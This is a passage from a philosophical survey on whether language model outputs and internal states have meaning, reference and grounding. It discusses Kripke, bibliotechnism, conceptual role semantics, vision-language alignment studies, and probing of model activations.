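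Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding. Most people never think about reference while they talk, and children use names successfully before they can explain what they are doing. So a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use names as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have even that.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to answer the objection while assuming that models have no mental states at all. He separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks later uses require only that the speaker not intend to deviate, a standard that any system without intentions meets. When a speaker first picks up a name, however, something has to tie future use to past use. Koch argues that a language model's design can do this in place of the intention people have, because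 training makes the model use words as the texts use them. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases like giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark, and building a system in which such cases don't arise also excludes them.

If the aardvark were called Muhammad, something would have to determine which of the millions of people with that name a model refers to when it writes about somebody's credit score. A human speaker's intention both selects a historical chain of uses of the name and joins the speaker to it. Koch's design can at best join the model to a chain. The surrounding text could select the chain, and models do use that text. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that they can distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Rhee accepts that models may inherit reference but thinks a historical chain alone can't explain how they make such distinctions. Rhee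 attributes this ability to the many relations among words that human practice has left in language and that training turns into numbers.

If Koch is right about names, his conclusion extends to many other words. Kripke thought that "gold" and "water" pass from speaker to speaker much as names do, and Koch adds social terms such as "money" and "point guard". Koch also considers Gareth Evans's rival theory, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. He thinks models can refer on this theory too, if statistical data about the text around a name count as information. This is a big assumption, because Evans was thinking of beliefs.

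*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the intentions behind their design can still give their outputs meaning and truth-value. The thermometer is a good precedent, since it can show a temperature nobody has ever thought about because its maker intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise an objection in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything. This objection counts less against Koch, who relies on how training works rather than on anyone's intentions.

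As the title of *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) suggests, Jessica Pepp drops the requirement that reference depend on intentions. Her *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes two sources of meaning. "Subjectivist" meaning comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words. "Consumerist" meaning comes from the language used, whatever its user believes or intends. Human language has both, but a language model's output has only consumerist meaning. Pepp thinks people who call its meaning an illusion have overlooked this second source.

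This is the simplest of the replies, and it explains why the output seems both meaningful and different from ordinary speech. But it needs an account of what counts as using a language. The ants' trail has the same shape as an English sentence, but presumably the ants aren't using English. A causal link to earlier English text would distinguish the model from the ants, and Lederman and Mahowald try to say what kind of link is needed.

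### Books, photocopiers and new names

A book's words refer to things even though the book has no intentions. If a faulty photocopier copies a page that blew into it, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, because it depends on the meaning the author gave the original. They ask whether language models might also be cultural technologies, which transmit what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. They call this view bibliotechnism.

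An obvious objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer it in stages, starting with an imaginary program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word is effectively a copy and refers to whatever the original did. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because its words were arranged by chance. A second imaginary program takes a sentence and swaps the names in it for other names from the text. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of a sentence somebody wrote.

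Structure is not quite enough, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense, as in their example "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They propose that the process producing the text must also be sensitive to *intelligibility*, meaning whether someone could understand the text according to the conventions of the language. As a rough test, they ask what the system would produce if its data were different. A language model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So its new sentences can inherit their meaning, because the words come from the training text and the process that combines them is sensitive to intelligibility.

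Inheriting reference from the training text accounts for old words in new arrangements, but new names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, now an old model, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state facts about them under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. No text in the training data uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the model can't have inherited this reference.

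The example is less clear than it looks, because Saint-Just was also on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day. If the model had settled on one of the two men, the name would refer to him. Otherwise, there may be no fact about which of them it refers to.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this problem. Suppose a model draws a boat out of keyboard characters, names its crooked mast "Tolly" and writes "Tolly is taller than the hull is long". They didn't run this test, but they thought it well within the abilities of models in 2024. We can check whether the sentence is true by counting characters, so it seems to be about that mast. But the mast didn't exist until the model drew it. Even if "Tolly" occurs somewhere in the training text, no one there used it for this mast, so the model has no chain to inherit. Koch's appeal to design doesn't help either, because there is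 no earlier use for the design to preserve.

A bibliotechnist could look for human intentions elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **The people who gave feedback in post-training.** Base models never received such feedback, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do the task well enough too.
- **The model's creators.** This runs into the two teams with identical models.
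- **The user who wrote the prompt.** The user may well intend the new name to stand for whatever the model describes. But a random process could have produced the same prompt, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer.
- **The reader.** If a reader's interpretation is enough, words that the wind traces in sand have meaning too. One could require that the interpretation give the reader knowledge, which the wind's writing doesn't. But imagine a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" on the night before it rains. Its listeners learn about the weather, and the croak still isn't a word of English.

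They think the reader is the most promising of these. For ordinary conversations, the user seems at least as good to me, since few people have firm intuitions about randomly generated prompts.

One could also accept that the model's other words refer but deny that "Tolly" does. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, but they spend more time on the possibility that models have intentions after all. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to fall doesn't meet this standard, because the law of gravity gives better predictions. By contrast, if you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history,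 it will say that Lu teaches students and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to assume that the model believes what you told it. Interpretationists don't require consciousness or any particular internal mechanism.

If models have intentions in this sense, they can introduce names as people do. They could also satisfy Kripke's condition for existing names, so the comparison with photocopiers would no longer be needed. But this argument persuades only those who already find interpretationism plausible. People who think intentions require something more, such as a particular kind of inner state, can instead treat the "Tolly" example as a reason to revise the theory of names.

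### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of these replies. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

They defend the first premise using examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the circumstances pointed to the other. Pronouns work similarly, as do words such as "tall", whose standard of comparison depends on what the speaker has in mind.

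They then extend the point to every word. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could assign them different meanings. Conventions settle what a word means in a given community, but a speaker must still intend to follow one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. These intentions can be implicit. Sita needn't think about conventions at all, as long as her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

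The argument from ambiguity proves less than this. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the circumstances, but not what happens when there is no intention and the circumstances all favor one meaning. If a model is answering a question about flying mammals, one might well say that the context makes "bat" refer to the animal. To rule this out, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the more general argument about conventions, which requires them to deny that training on a community's text is a way of latching on to its conventions.

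Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for the second premise are partly technical. They say that breaking text into tokens loses information about which units are meaningful, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. But the two meanings share only a starting vector, which attention then adjusts to the context, as Millière and Buckner explain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", but part of post-training rewards whole responses. They add that a transformer cannot distinguish vectors that encode language from vectors that encode amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. They can still argue that any set of vectors, however sensitive to context, is open to many interpretations. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea replies that a description of neurons firing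 doesn't include intentions either, yet people have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism, but they argue that deferring to other speakers also requires an intention. Kripke required one too, as his aardvark example shows. They add that a general intention to speak as the community does isn't enough, because a speaker needs specific intentions to settle which sense of "bat" or which person named Muhammad they mean. Even a speaker who merely repeats a name has a concept that ties their use to its source, and would need a new concept to give the name to a pet. In their view, models have nothing that could play this role. A causal link alone isn't enough, because effects don't generally represent their causes.

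They make a similar reply to the comparison with photocopiers. A copier preserves meaning because it hardly changes an author's text, whereas a careless enough handwritten copy could lose what the author meant. They also doubt that models are sensitive to intelligibility. If people had spoken English*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings, a model trained on their text would have learned the same weights and produced the same output.

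This needn't trouble an externalist. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids. Two identical models could likewise refer to different things if one inherited its words from English and the other from English*. Speakers of English* would find the second model's output intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can object that the people on both planets had intentions, but that objection returns to their first premise.

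Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that we can understand a language model's outputs and learn from them even if the outputs mean nothing, because readers supply the meaning. When we read "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", we pretend that a competent speaker of English wrote it, and we choose the interpretation that answers our question and is most likely to teach us something. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. They seem willing to rely on it themselves, since they cite ChatGPT for the average height of a five-year-old boy.

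Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that we can gain knowledge from a signal with no linguistic meaning, as the frog shows, so the usefulness of chatbots doesn't refute them. But pretending doesn't explain why the sentences so often turn out true on the interpretation we choose. To explain that, we need an account of how the training text and the model's workings make its output track the facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also note that if the outputs assert nothing, they aren't testimony, and they leave open how else we learn from them.

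### What a sentence means and what someone means by it

Suppose you see a man across the street, mistake him for your neighbour Tom and say "Tom's up early". The semantic reference of "Tom" is your neighbour, who is still in bed, but the speaker's reference is the man across the street, because he is the person you meant. This is the distinction between linguistic meaning and speaker meaning, applied to names.

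Koch argues only that models' words have semantic reference. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, he sets aside whether the model itself refers to anything. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green replies that Koch's appeal to the causal theory is needlessly controversial. Green prefers an approach inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do with words, such as promising and warning. Koch has since defended his Kripkean account.

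Separating what a model's words refer to from what the model believes or intends removes some of the disagreement. If a chatbot writes that the last train leaves at 11:40 when it actually leaves at 11:10, we can say that the sentence is about a train and is false. This requires the words to have their usual meanings, and externalism gives good, though not conclusive, reasons to think they do. It doesn't follow that the chatbot believed anything about the train, intended to inform the passenger or lied. Those claims would need evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions, which the history of the word "train" doesn't provide.

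## Meaning as a place in a network of concepts

Two expressions can refer to the same thing and still differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both names without knowing this. So even if a language model's words inherit their reference from the training text, reference is only part of meaning.

According to conceptual role semantics, the rest of a concept's meaning, or even all of it, is its place in a network of inferences and relations with other concepts. Someone who has the concept "prime number", for example, can infer that 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, that 9 is not, because 3 also divides it, and that 2 is the only even prime. If someone couldn't draw any of these inferences, we would say they lacked the concept, however fluently they used the words.

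*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) recommends theories of this kind for interpreting language models because they tie meaning less directly to the external world. If such a theory is right, Bender and Koller's first premise leaves out much of meaning, and text is a good place to look for the missing part.

### The postage stamp

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) begin with words for which reference seems to matter little. We can't point to an object for "justice". "Perpetual motion machine" can't refer to anything, yet we understand it well enough to explain why nobody will ever build one.

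They then argue that the same is true of ordinary objects. We can all picture a postage stamp, but a stamp could also be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Very roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept is determined by its relations to payment, letters and delivery rather than by reference. Those relations also determine what the word refers to.

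The example shows that we don't learn "stamp" by memorising a list of stamps. It doesn't show that reference is unimportant, because "letter" and "payment" must themselves be about something to pick out stamps. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

People's concepts shape what they write, so text contains evidence about those concepts, much as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity. Piantadosi and Hill say that once a model assigns a high probability to "postage stamps" being "affixed" to "letters" so that they can be "delivered", it has acquired important pieces of the conceptual role of a postage stamp. To find out how much of that role it has, we would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They think we can't learn this from the training data and the objective,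 which is a reason not to conclude quickly that models have meaning or that they lack it.

### Association and inference

The obvious objection is that one word can make another likely without implying it, as "salt" does with "pepper". Conversely, "oculist" implies "doctor" even if the two words rarely occur together. A perfect predictor of human writing would also repeat bad inferences wherever people make them. For example, many people say that tails is due after a coin has landed heads five times.

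A defender can reply that good prediction requires telling these cases apart. If the coin appears in a statistics textbook, the next sentence probably gives the chance of tails as still one half. To predict the words of both gamblers and textbooks well, a model has to track which conclusions follow and who gets them wrong. Post-training on checkable problems goes further by rewarding the answer that follows from the problem, even when another answer is more common. The objection, though strong against tables of word counts, is therefore much weaker against finished models.

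Current models seem to rely on association more than people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models an exercise that psychologists had given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, the model listed four properties, situations or associations. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations) and checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.37, while two groups of people would score about 0.97. In a second exercise with 236 abstract words, the best models scored 0.33 and people scored 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did no better.

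The result was quite different when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 scales, such as emotion, morality and colour. The best model scored 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. So the models have much of the information, but when they list properties freely, they don't use it as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this to training on prediction. Post-training is another possible cause, because a model that has learned to be a helpful assistant may give something like a dictionary entry where a person would mention a feeling.

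### Do any two people share a concept?

If a concept's meaning is its place in the whole network, a change anywhere in the network changes every meaning in it. Philosophers call this holism, and Piantadosi and Hill welcome a mild version of it. They note that when credit cards changed what counts as payment, the concept of a postage stamp changed too, and everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

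Critics think holism makes communication impossible. A stamp collector and a child have very different beliefs about stamps, so under holism they would mean different things by "stamp" and could never disagree about a stamp. By the same reasoning, no language model could mean what we mean.

One reply is that only some connections are part of a word's meaning. The meaning of "stamp" would include the fact that stamps pay for postage, but not the fact that your uncle collects them. But nobody has found an agreed way to decide which connections count. A better reply is that communication requires only similar concepts. Xie and Alanwar describe a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin". Each person assumed that everyone else meant the same thing they did. These people can presumably still talk about penguins, so a model's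 concepts needn't be identical to ours either.

Before we can say how similar two networks are, however, we have to know which points in one correspond to which points in the other. For two English speakers, we can start with the words they share. A network of words and a network of the things people see have no labels in common, so we would have to match them by their structure alone.

### Swapping red and green

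Suppose there are only four colours, placed at the corners of a square in the order red, yellow, green, blue. The distance between two corners represents how different the colours look. A learner has worked out all these distances from text but has never seen a colour. We then give it four unlabelled coloured cards and let it measure how different they look from one another. Can it put the right word on each card?

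| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Green | 5.7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 4 | 5.7 | 4 | 0 |

The learner can't work out from the distances alone which word belongs on which card. Red and green are both 4 away from yellow and 4 away from blue, so if the learner swaps the labels "red" and "green", every distance between the words still equals the distance between the cards. Of the 24 possible labellings, 8 match all the distances, and only one of those is right.

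Now add orange, on the side of the square between red and yellow:

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.1 |

If the learner swaps "red" and "green" now, it expects the orange card to be 1 away from the card it has labelled "red", but it measures a distance of 5. Of the 120 possible labellings of five cards, only the correct one fits.

Real colours are also uneven in ways that help. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Text also links red to blood and green to grass, so a learner that swapped red and green would have to swap blood and grass too, and then everything connected to them. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which a text-trained model recovered much of the geometry of colour. They also cite Patel and Pavlick, who found that models needed only a few examples to line this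 geometry up with real colours.

But the learner in the puzzle already knew that the cards showed colours. Five villages could lie at these distances in kilometres, and nothing in the tables makes them about colours rather than villages. An uneven structure can settle which point matches which once we know what to match it with, but not what the structure is about. The imaginary language English*, which has the same sentences as English but different meanings, raises this problem for a whole language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that conceptual roles alone can give a model's outputs meaning. Rhee reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière also think relations among words are not enough.

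Defenders of conceptual roles can respond in two main ways. They can count links to perception and action as part of a concept's role. A model trained only on text would then lack part of the role for "red" but perhaps none of it for "prime number". Or they can say that something else, such as the word's history, fixes reference, and use the role to explain what the speaker understands. The second option suits language models better, because the model would inherit what "red" refers to from the people who wrote the text, and its network of concepts would determine how much it knows about red.

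### Matching words to pictures

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried a version of the card puzzle on real models. For each of ten kinds of things, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and, separately, a language model's vectors for several descriptions. A program that was given no correct pairs then searched for the pairing of words with pictures that best preserved the distances between kinds.

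There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten words with ten sets of pictures, and a random pairing gets one in ten right on average. Matching with the best vision model, DINOv2, which had learned from images without any text, was 80% correct on one set of pictures and 100% correct on another. So for these ten concepts, the structures learned from text and from images are similar enough, and uneven enough, to be matched.

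The method did worse with more categories, even though Schnaus and colleagues chose the categories that suited it best. They name symmetry as one obstacle, which is the red–green problem again. Another is that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no matching picture.

They were building on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was greater for better language models.

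Later work has weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can look similar just because they are large. With long vectors and few examples, even unrelated models resemble each other somewhat. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues measured these effects by shuffling which items were paired. When they corrected for them, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Vision and language models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

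Even the agreement about neighbours is rough. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photo of a car may not be very similar to it, because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million items, and the overlap between vision and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed with each other far more than that. With more to choose from, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable ways of organising cars.

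Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words to test whether the limited agreement between language and vision models arises because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. They conclude that text and images share broad categories but not the fine structure within them.

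These experiments tested whether concepts could be matched by structure alone, or whether the structure was the same throughout. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested how well concepts could be matched when some of the matches were already known. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal states that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to find a rotation that aligns these directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, with those in Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images.

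"Dog" and "elephant" were not among the 1,446 words. But when Murphy and Brostow rotated the text model's direction from "dog" to "elephant" into the second model and added it while that model processed a photo of a dog, the model answered that the photo showed an elephant.

Qwen3-VL has also learned from text, which might explain the success. Murphy and Brostow therefore tried image classifiers that had only learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. They fitted a rotation on fewer than 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a word's rotated direction raised the score of the right category above almost all the others. This is much like Julian Michael's octopus, which could find lavender after seeing a few other colours. The relations a model learns from text apply to the visible world, but the first matches between words and images have to come from somewhere else.

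### The parts of use that nobody writes down

Conceptual role semantics is closely related to Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. But use includes more than text. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. A transcript would contain the word but not the slab or the assistant fetching it.

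Christoph Durt, Thomas Fuchs and Tom Froese think that language models do so well because people use language in highly patterned ways, and text captures many of the patterns. But text captures only part of how people use language, because people speak while doing, perceiving and feeling things, and most of this never gets into writing.

Piantadosi and Hill also accept that text preserves only some of the ways people use concepts, but they warn that it is hard to guess how much a learner could recover from it. A record of a pendulum's position at each moment also reveals its speed, although nobody measured it. Mathematicians have shown that, for more complicated systems, measurements of one quantity are sometimes enough to reconstruct the whole system's geometry. Nobody has shown that text meets the conditions for such a result, so we need experiments.

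*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests comparing the concepts of models with grounding to those of models without it. If we can't measure any difference, there is little reason to insist that grounding matters. Concepts tied to the senses are a good place to look for a difference, because people learn about smells, for example, largely by smelling things.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from two earlier surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, in versions that are now old, and they rated each word on 18 scales, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model agreed with individual people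 as well as people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Comparisons in which the model did as well as people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | smell, taste, touch | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | hand, foot, torso | 2 of 20 |

All six successes in the last two rows were GPT-4's. On vision and touch, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. A model that has learned from millions of writers may well answer like an average, and an average rating usually predicts one person's answer better than another person's rating does. This makes GPT-4's agreement with people less impressive and the failures on the sensory and motor scales more significant.

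Newer results suggest that language models still have difficulty with the senses. Chlapanis and colleagues found that two small Gemma 3 models did much worse than people on sensory scales but fairly well on most others. However, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. Models may therefore fall short partly because they haven't learned to express what they know as a number.

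The ratings also test only one kind of knowledge about the senses. A model with perfect scores would correctly rate how much people rely on smell when they experience flowers, but it could still have no information about what a rose smells like or how the smell differs from a lily's.

### What training on images adds

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues used this difference to estimate what images contribute. If images help, the gains should be largest on scales closely related to vision. People's ratings of how easy a word is to picture are closely related to their ratings for vision, while their ratings for taste are almost unrelated to them.

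The gains followed this pattern. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch is one of the scales related to vision, so learning from images may also teach a model something about how things feel.

But the newer models differed from the older ones in many ways besides training on images, and the companies published little about the training, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and take this as support for their general finding. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text model, so its result suggests that better training on text might produce much of the improvement they attribute to images. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what language and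 the senses contribute to concepts. Separating them properly would require pairs of models that differ only in whether they trained on images.

Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which adding images brought models closer to people on concrete words but made little difference on abstract ones. Images also leave out a lot, such as the weight of a suitcase someone is carrying and the effort of lifting it. Harnad would add that learning what things are requires acting on them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models' poor results on movement may reflect their lack of a body.

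### Which parts of meaning text carries

A model can get more of the meaning of some concepts from text than of others. Most or all of the meaning of "prime number" lies in its relations to other concepts, which are all available in writing. For "lavender", text contains the relations to other colours and things, but probably not how the colour looks. The evidence that models can get meaning from text is weakest for words like "lift", where much of what people know comes from moving their own bodies.

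Text also captures the broad structure of the visible world, well enough for a program to match ten words to ten sets of pictures without help, but it captures much less of the fine structure. Structure alone does not determine what that structure is about, so a text-trained model has to rely on something else for that, such as the history of its words.

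## Whether a model's internal states represent the world

A model's word "Paris" might refer to the city because of the word's history, even if nothing inside the model represents the city. Whether anything does depends on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Some of these might represent the city or its location, as some state of your brain presumably does, or they might only help the model predict which words go together.

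Engineers often use "representation" for any activation pattern that correlates with something in the input. Philosophers of mind usually require more than correlation, and researchers can test some of those requirements.

### Information, use and error

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, meaning it varies reliably with it. The system must also use the information, so that changing the state would change the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is about. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent it for the tree because the tree doesn't use that information.

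A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a frog has a neural state that makes it strike with its tongue. Flies usually cause the state, but bees sometimes do. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee", and a frog that struck at a bee would have made no mistake.

The usual solution appeals to a state's function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. Similarly, the function of the frog's state is to indicate flies if frogs have it today because it led earlier frogs to flies. If a bee triggers the state, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly. Learning can also give a state a function within a single lifetime. A state doesn't have to succeed often to have a function. An animal's predator alarm may be wrong most of the time and still help it survive, because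 a needless escape does much less harm than a missed predator.

A representation is therefore a state that carries information about something, that the system uses for that information, and that can be wrong because its function is to carry that information.

### Testing for grammatical number

Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with the question of whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as plural. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

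Researchers first use a probe to test whether a model's activations contain a piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They collect sentences of both kinds, record the model's activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell the two apart. They then test it on new sentences. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "plural" if the total is positive. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but in a small example with *h* = (2, 1) and weights *w* = (3, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, so the probe outputs "plural".

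Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is there. The model might never use it. To test for use, researchers intervene on the activation. They can erase what the probe reads by subtracting just enough of *w* to bring the score to zero:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w = (2, 1) - \frac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

If erasing information about grammatical number makes the model get agreement wrong but otherwise leaves it working normally, the model was relying on that information. Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that erasing it did impair agreement. Subtracting twice as much as the erasure did gives (−0.4, −2.2), which has a score of −10. The probe now classifies the state as singular, and a model that uses this state should switch to "is".

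The same tools can help diagnose a mistake. Suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". It may have encoded the subject as plural, or encoded it as singular and failed to use that when choosing the verb. If the probe's output is "plural", and shifting the activation to "singular" makes the model write "is", then the mistake probably came from a state that encoded the wrong number.

But this diagnosis assumes that the state is supposed to indicate the number of the subject. We could instead say it indicates the number of whichever noun most influences the model. "Cabinets" is plural, so on that reading the state was correct and the error arose elsewhere. The probe and the interventions would give the same results either way, so we need to know what the state is for to choose between the readings.

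It is fairly easy to explain why training would preserve a state because it tracks the grammatical number of a subject. In most writing the verb agrees with its subject, so tracking the subject's number improves prediction. But grammatical number is a fact about language, and it is much less clear why training on text would select a state because it tracks something outside language.

### The vector grounding problem

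Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. It is Harnad's dictionary problem applied to vectors: can a text-trained model's vectors be about dogs or rainstorms without an interpreter to make them so? *The Vector Grounding Problem* separates five things that people call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
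| Sensorimotor | a concept and representations of sensing or moving | "football" and the sight of a pitch |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | what two speakers take a remark to mean | asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | words and a store of information | a medical program looking up rules about infections |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations. Linking the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog helps only if the image is already about dogs. They allow that words such as "and" may be an exception, since the meaning of such words may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

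Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment in their 2023 preprint to show that sensory data don't guarantee referential grounding. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearer perceives and does from birth. Engineers train a model on the recordings of millions of people to predict the next few seconds of each. The model's concepts would be richly linked to sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would only be predicting recordings of other people's encounters with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that these recordings contain far more information about the world than text does.

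They classify Harnad's own solution as sensorimotor grounding and reject it. This is a little unfair to Harnad, since the trial and error he requires is close to what they require, namely a flow of information from the world and a history of selection for carrying that information.

A model's states can carry information about the world because they can inherit some of the information in its training text. This link is indirect, but so are many of the links people rely on. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it because others have told them about it. As with inherited reference, though, such indirect links are common. It is harder to show that any of a model's states have the function of carrying information about the world.

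### What training selects for

Patrick Butlin doubts that prediction could give them such a function, and Millière and Buckner agree that prediction looks unsuitable for this. A prediction succeeds if it matches the text. If most writers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward a model for writing "Sydney". The states that training selected would track what people write about the capital, whether or not it was true.

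Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer relies mainly on post-training. They imagine that the people who compare a model's answers judge them only by how true they are, so an answer's success depends on the world. If an internal state survives this training because it carries information that makes answers true, carrying that information is its function. The state misrepresents when it leads the model to a false answer. A model that often states falsehoods can still have such states, just as a predator alarm can have the function of signaling predators even if it is usually wrong.

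The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is relatively marginal and isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states are about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is separate from whether its states are about something, since simple animals have states that represent the world but do nothing impressive with them.

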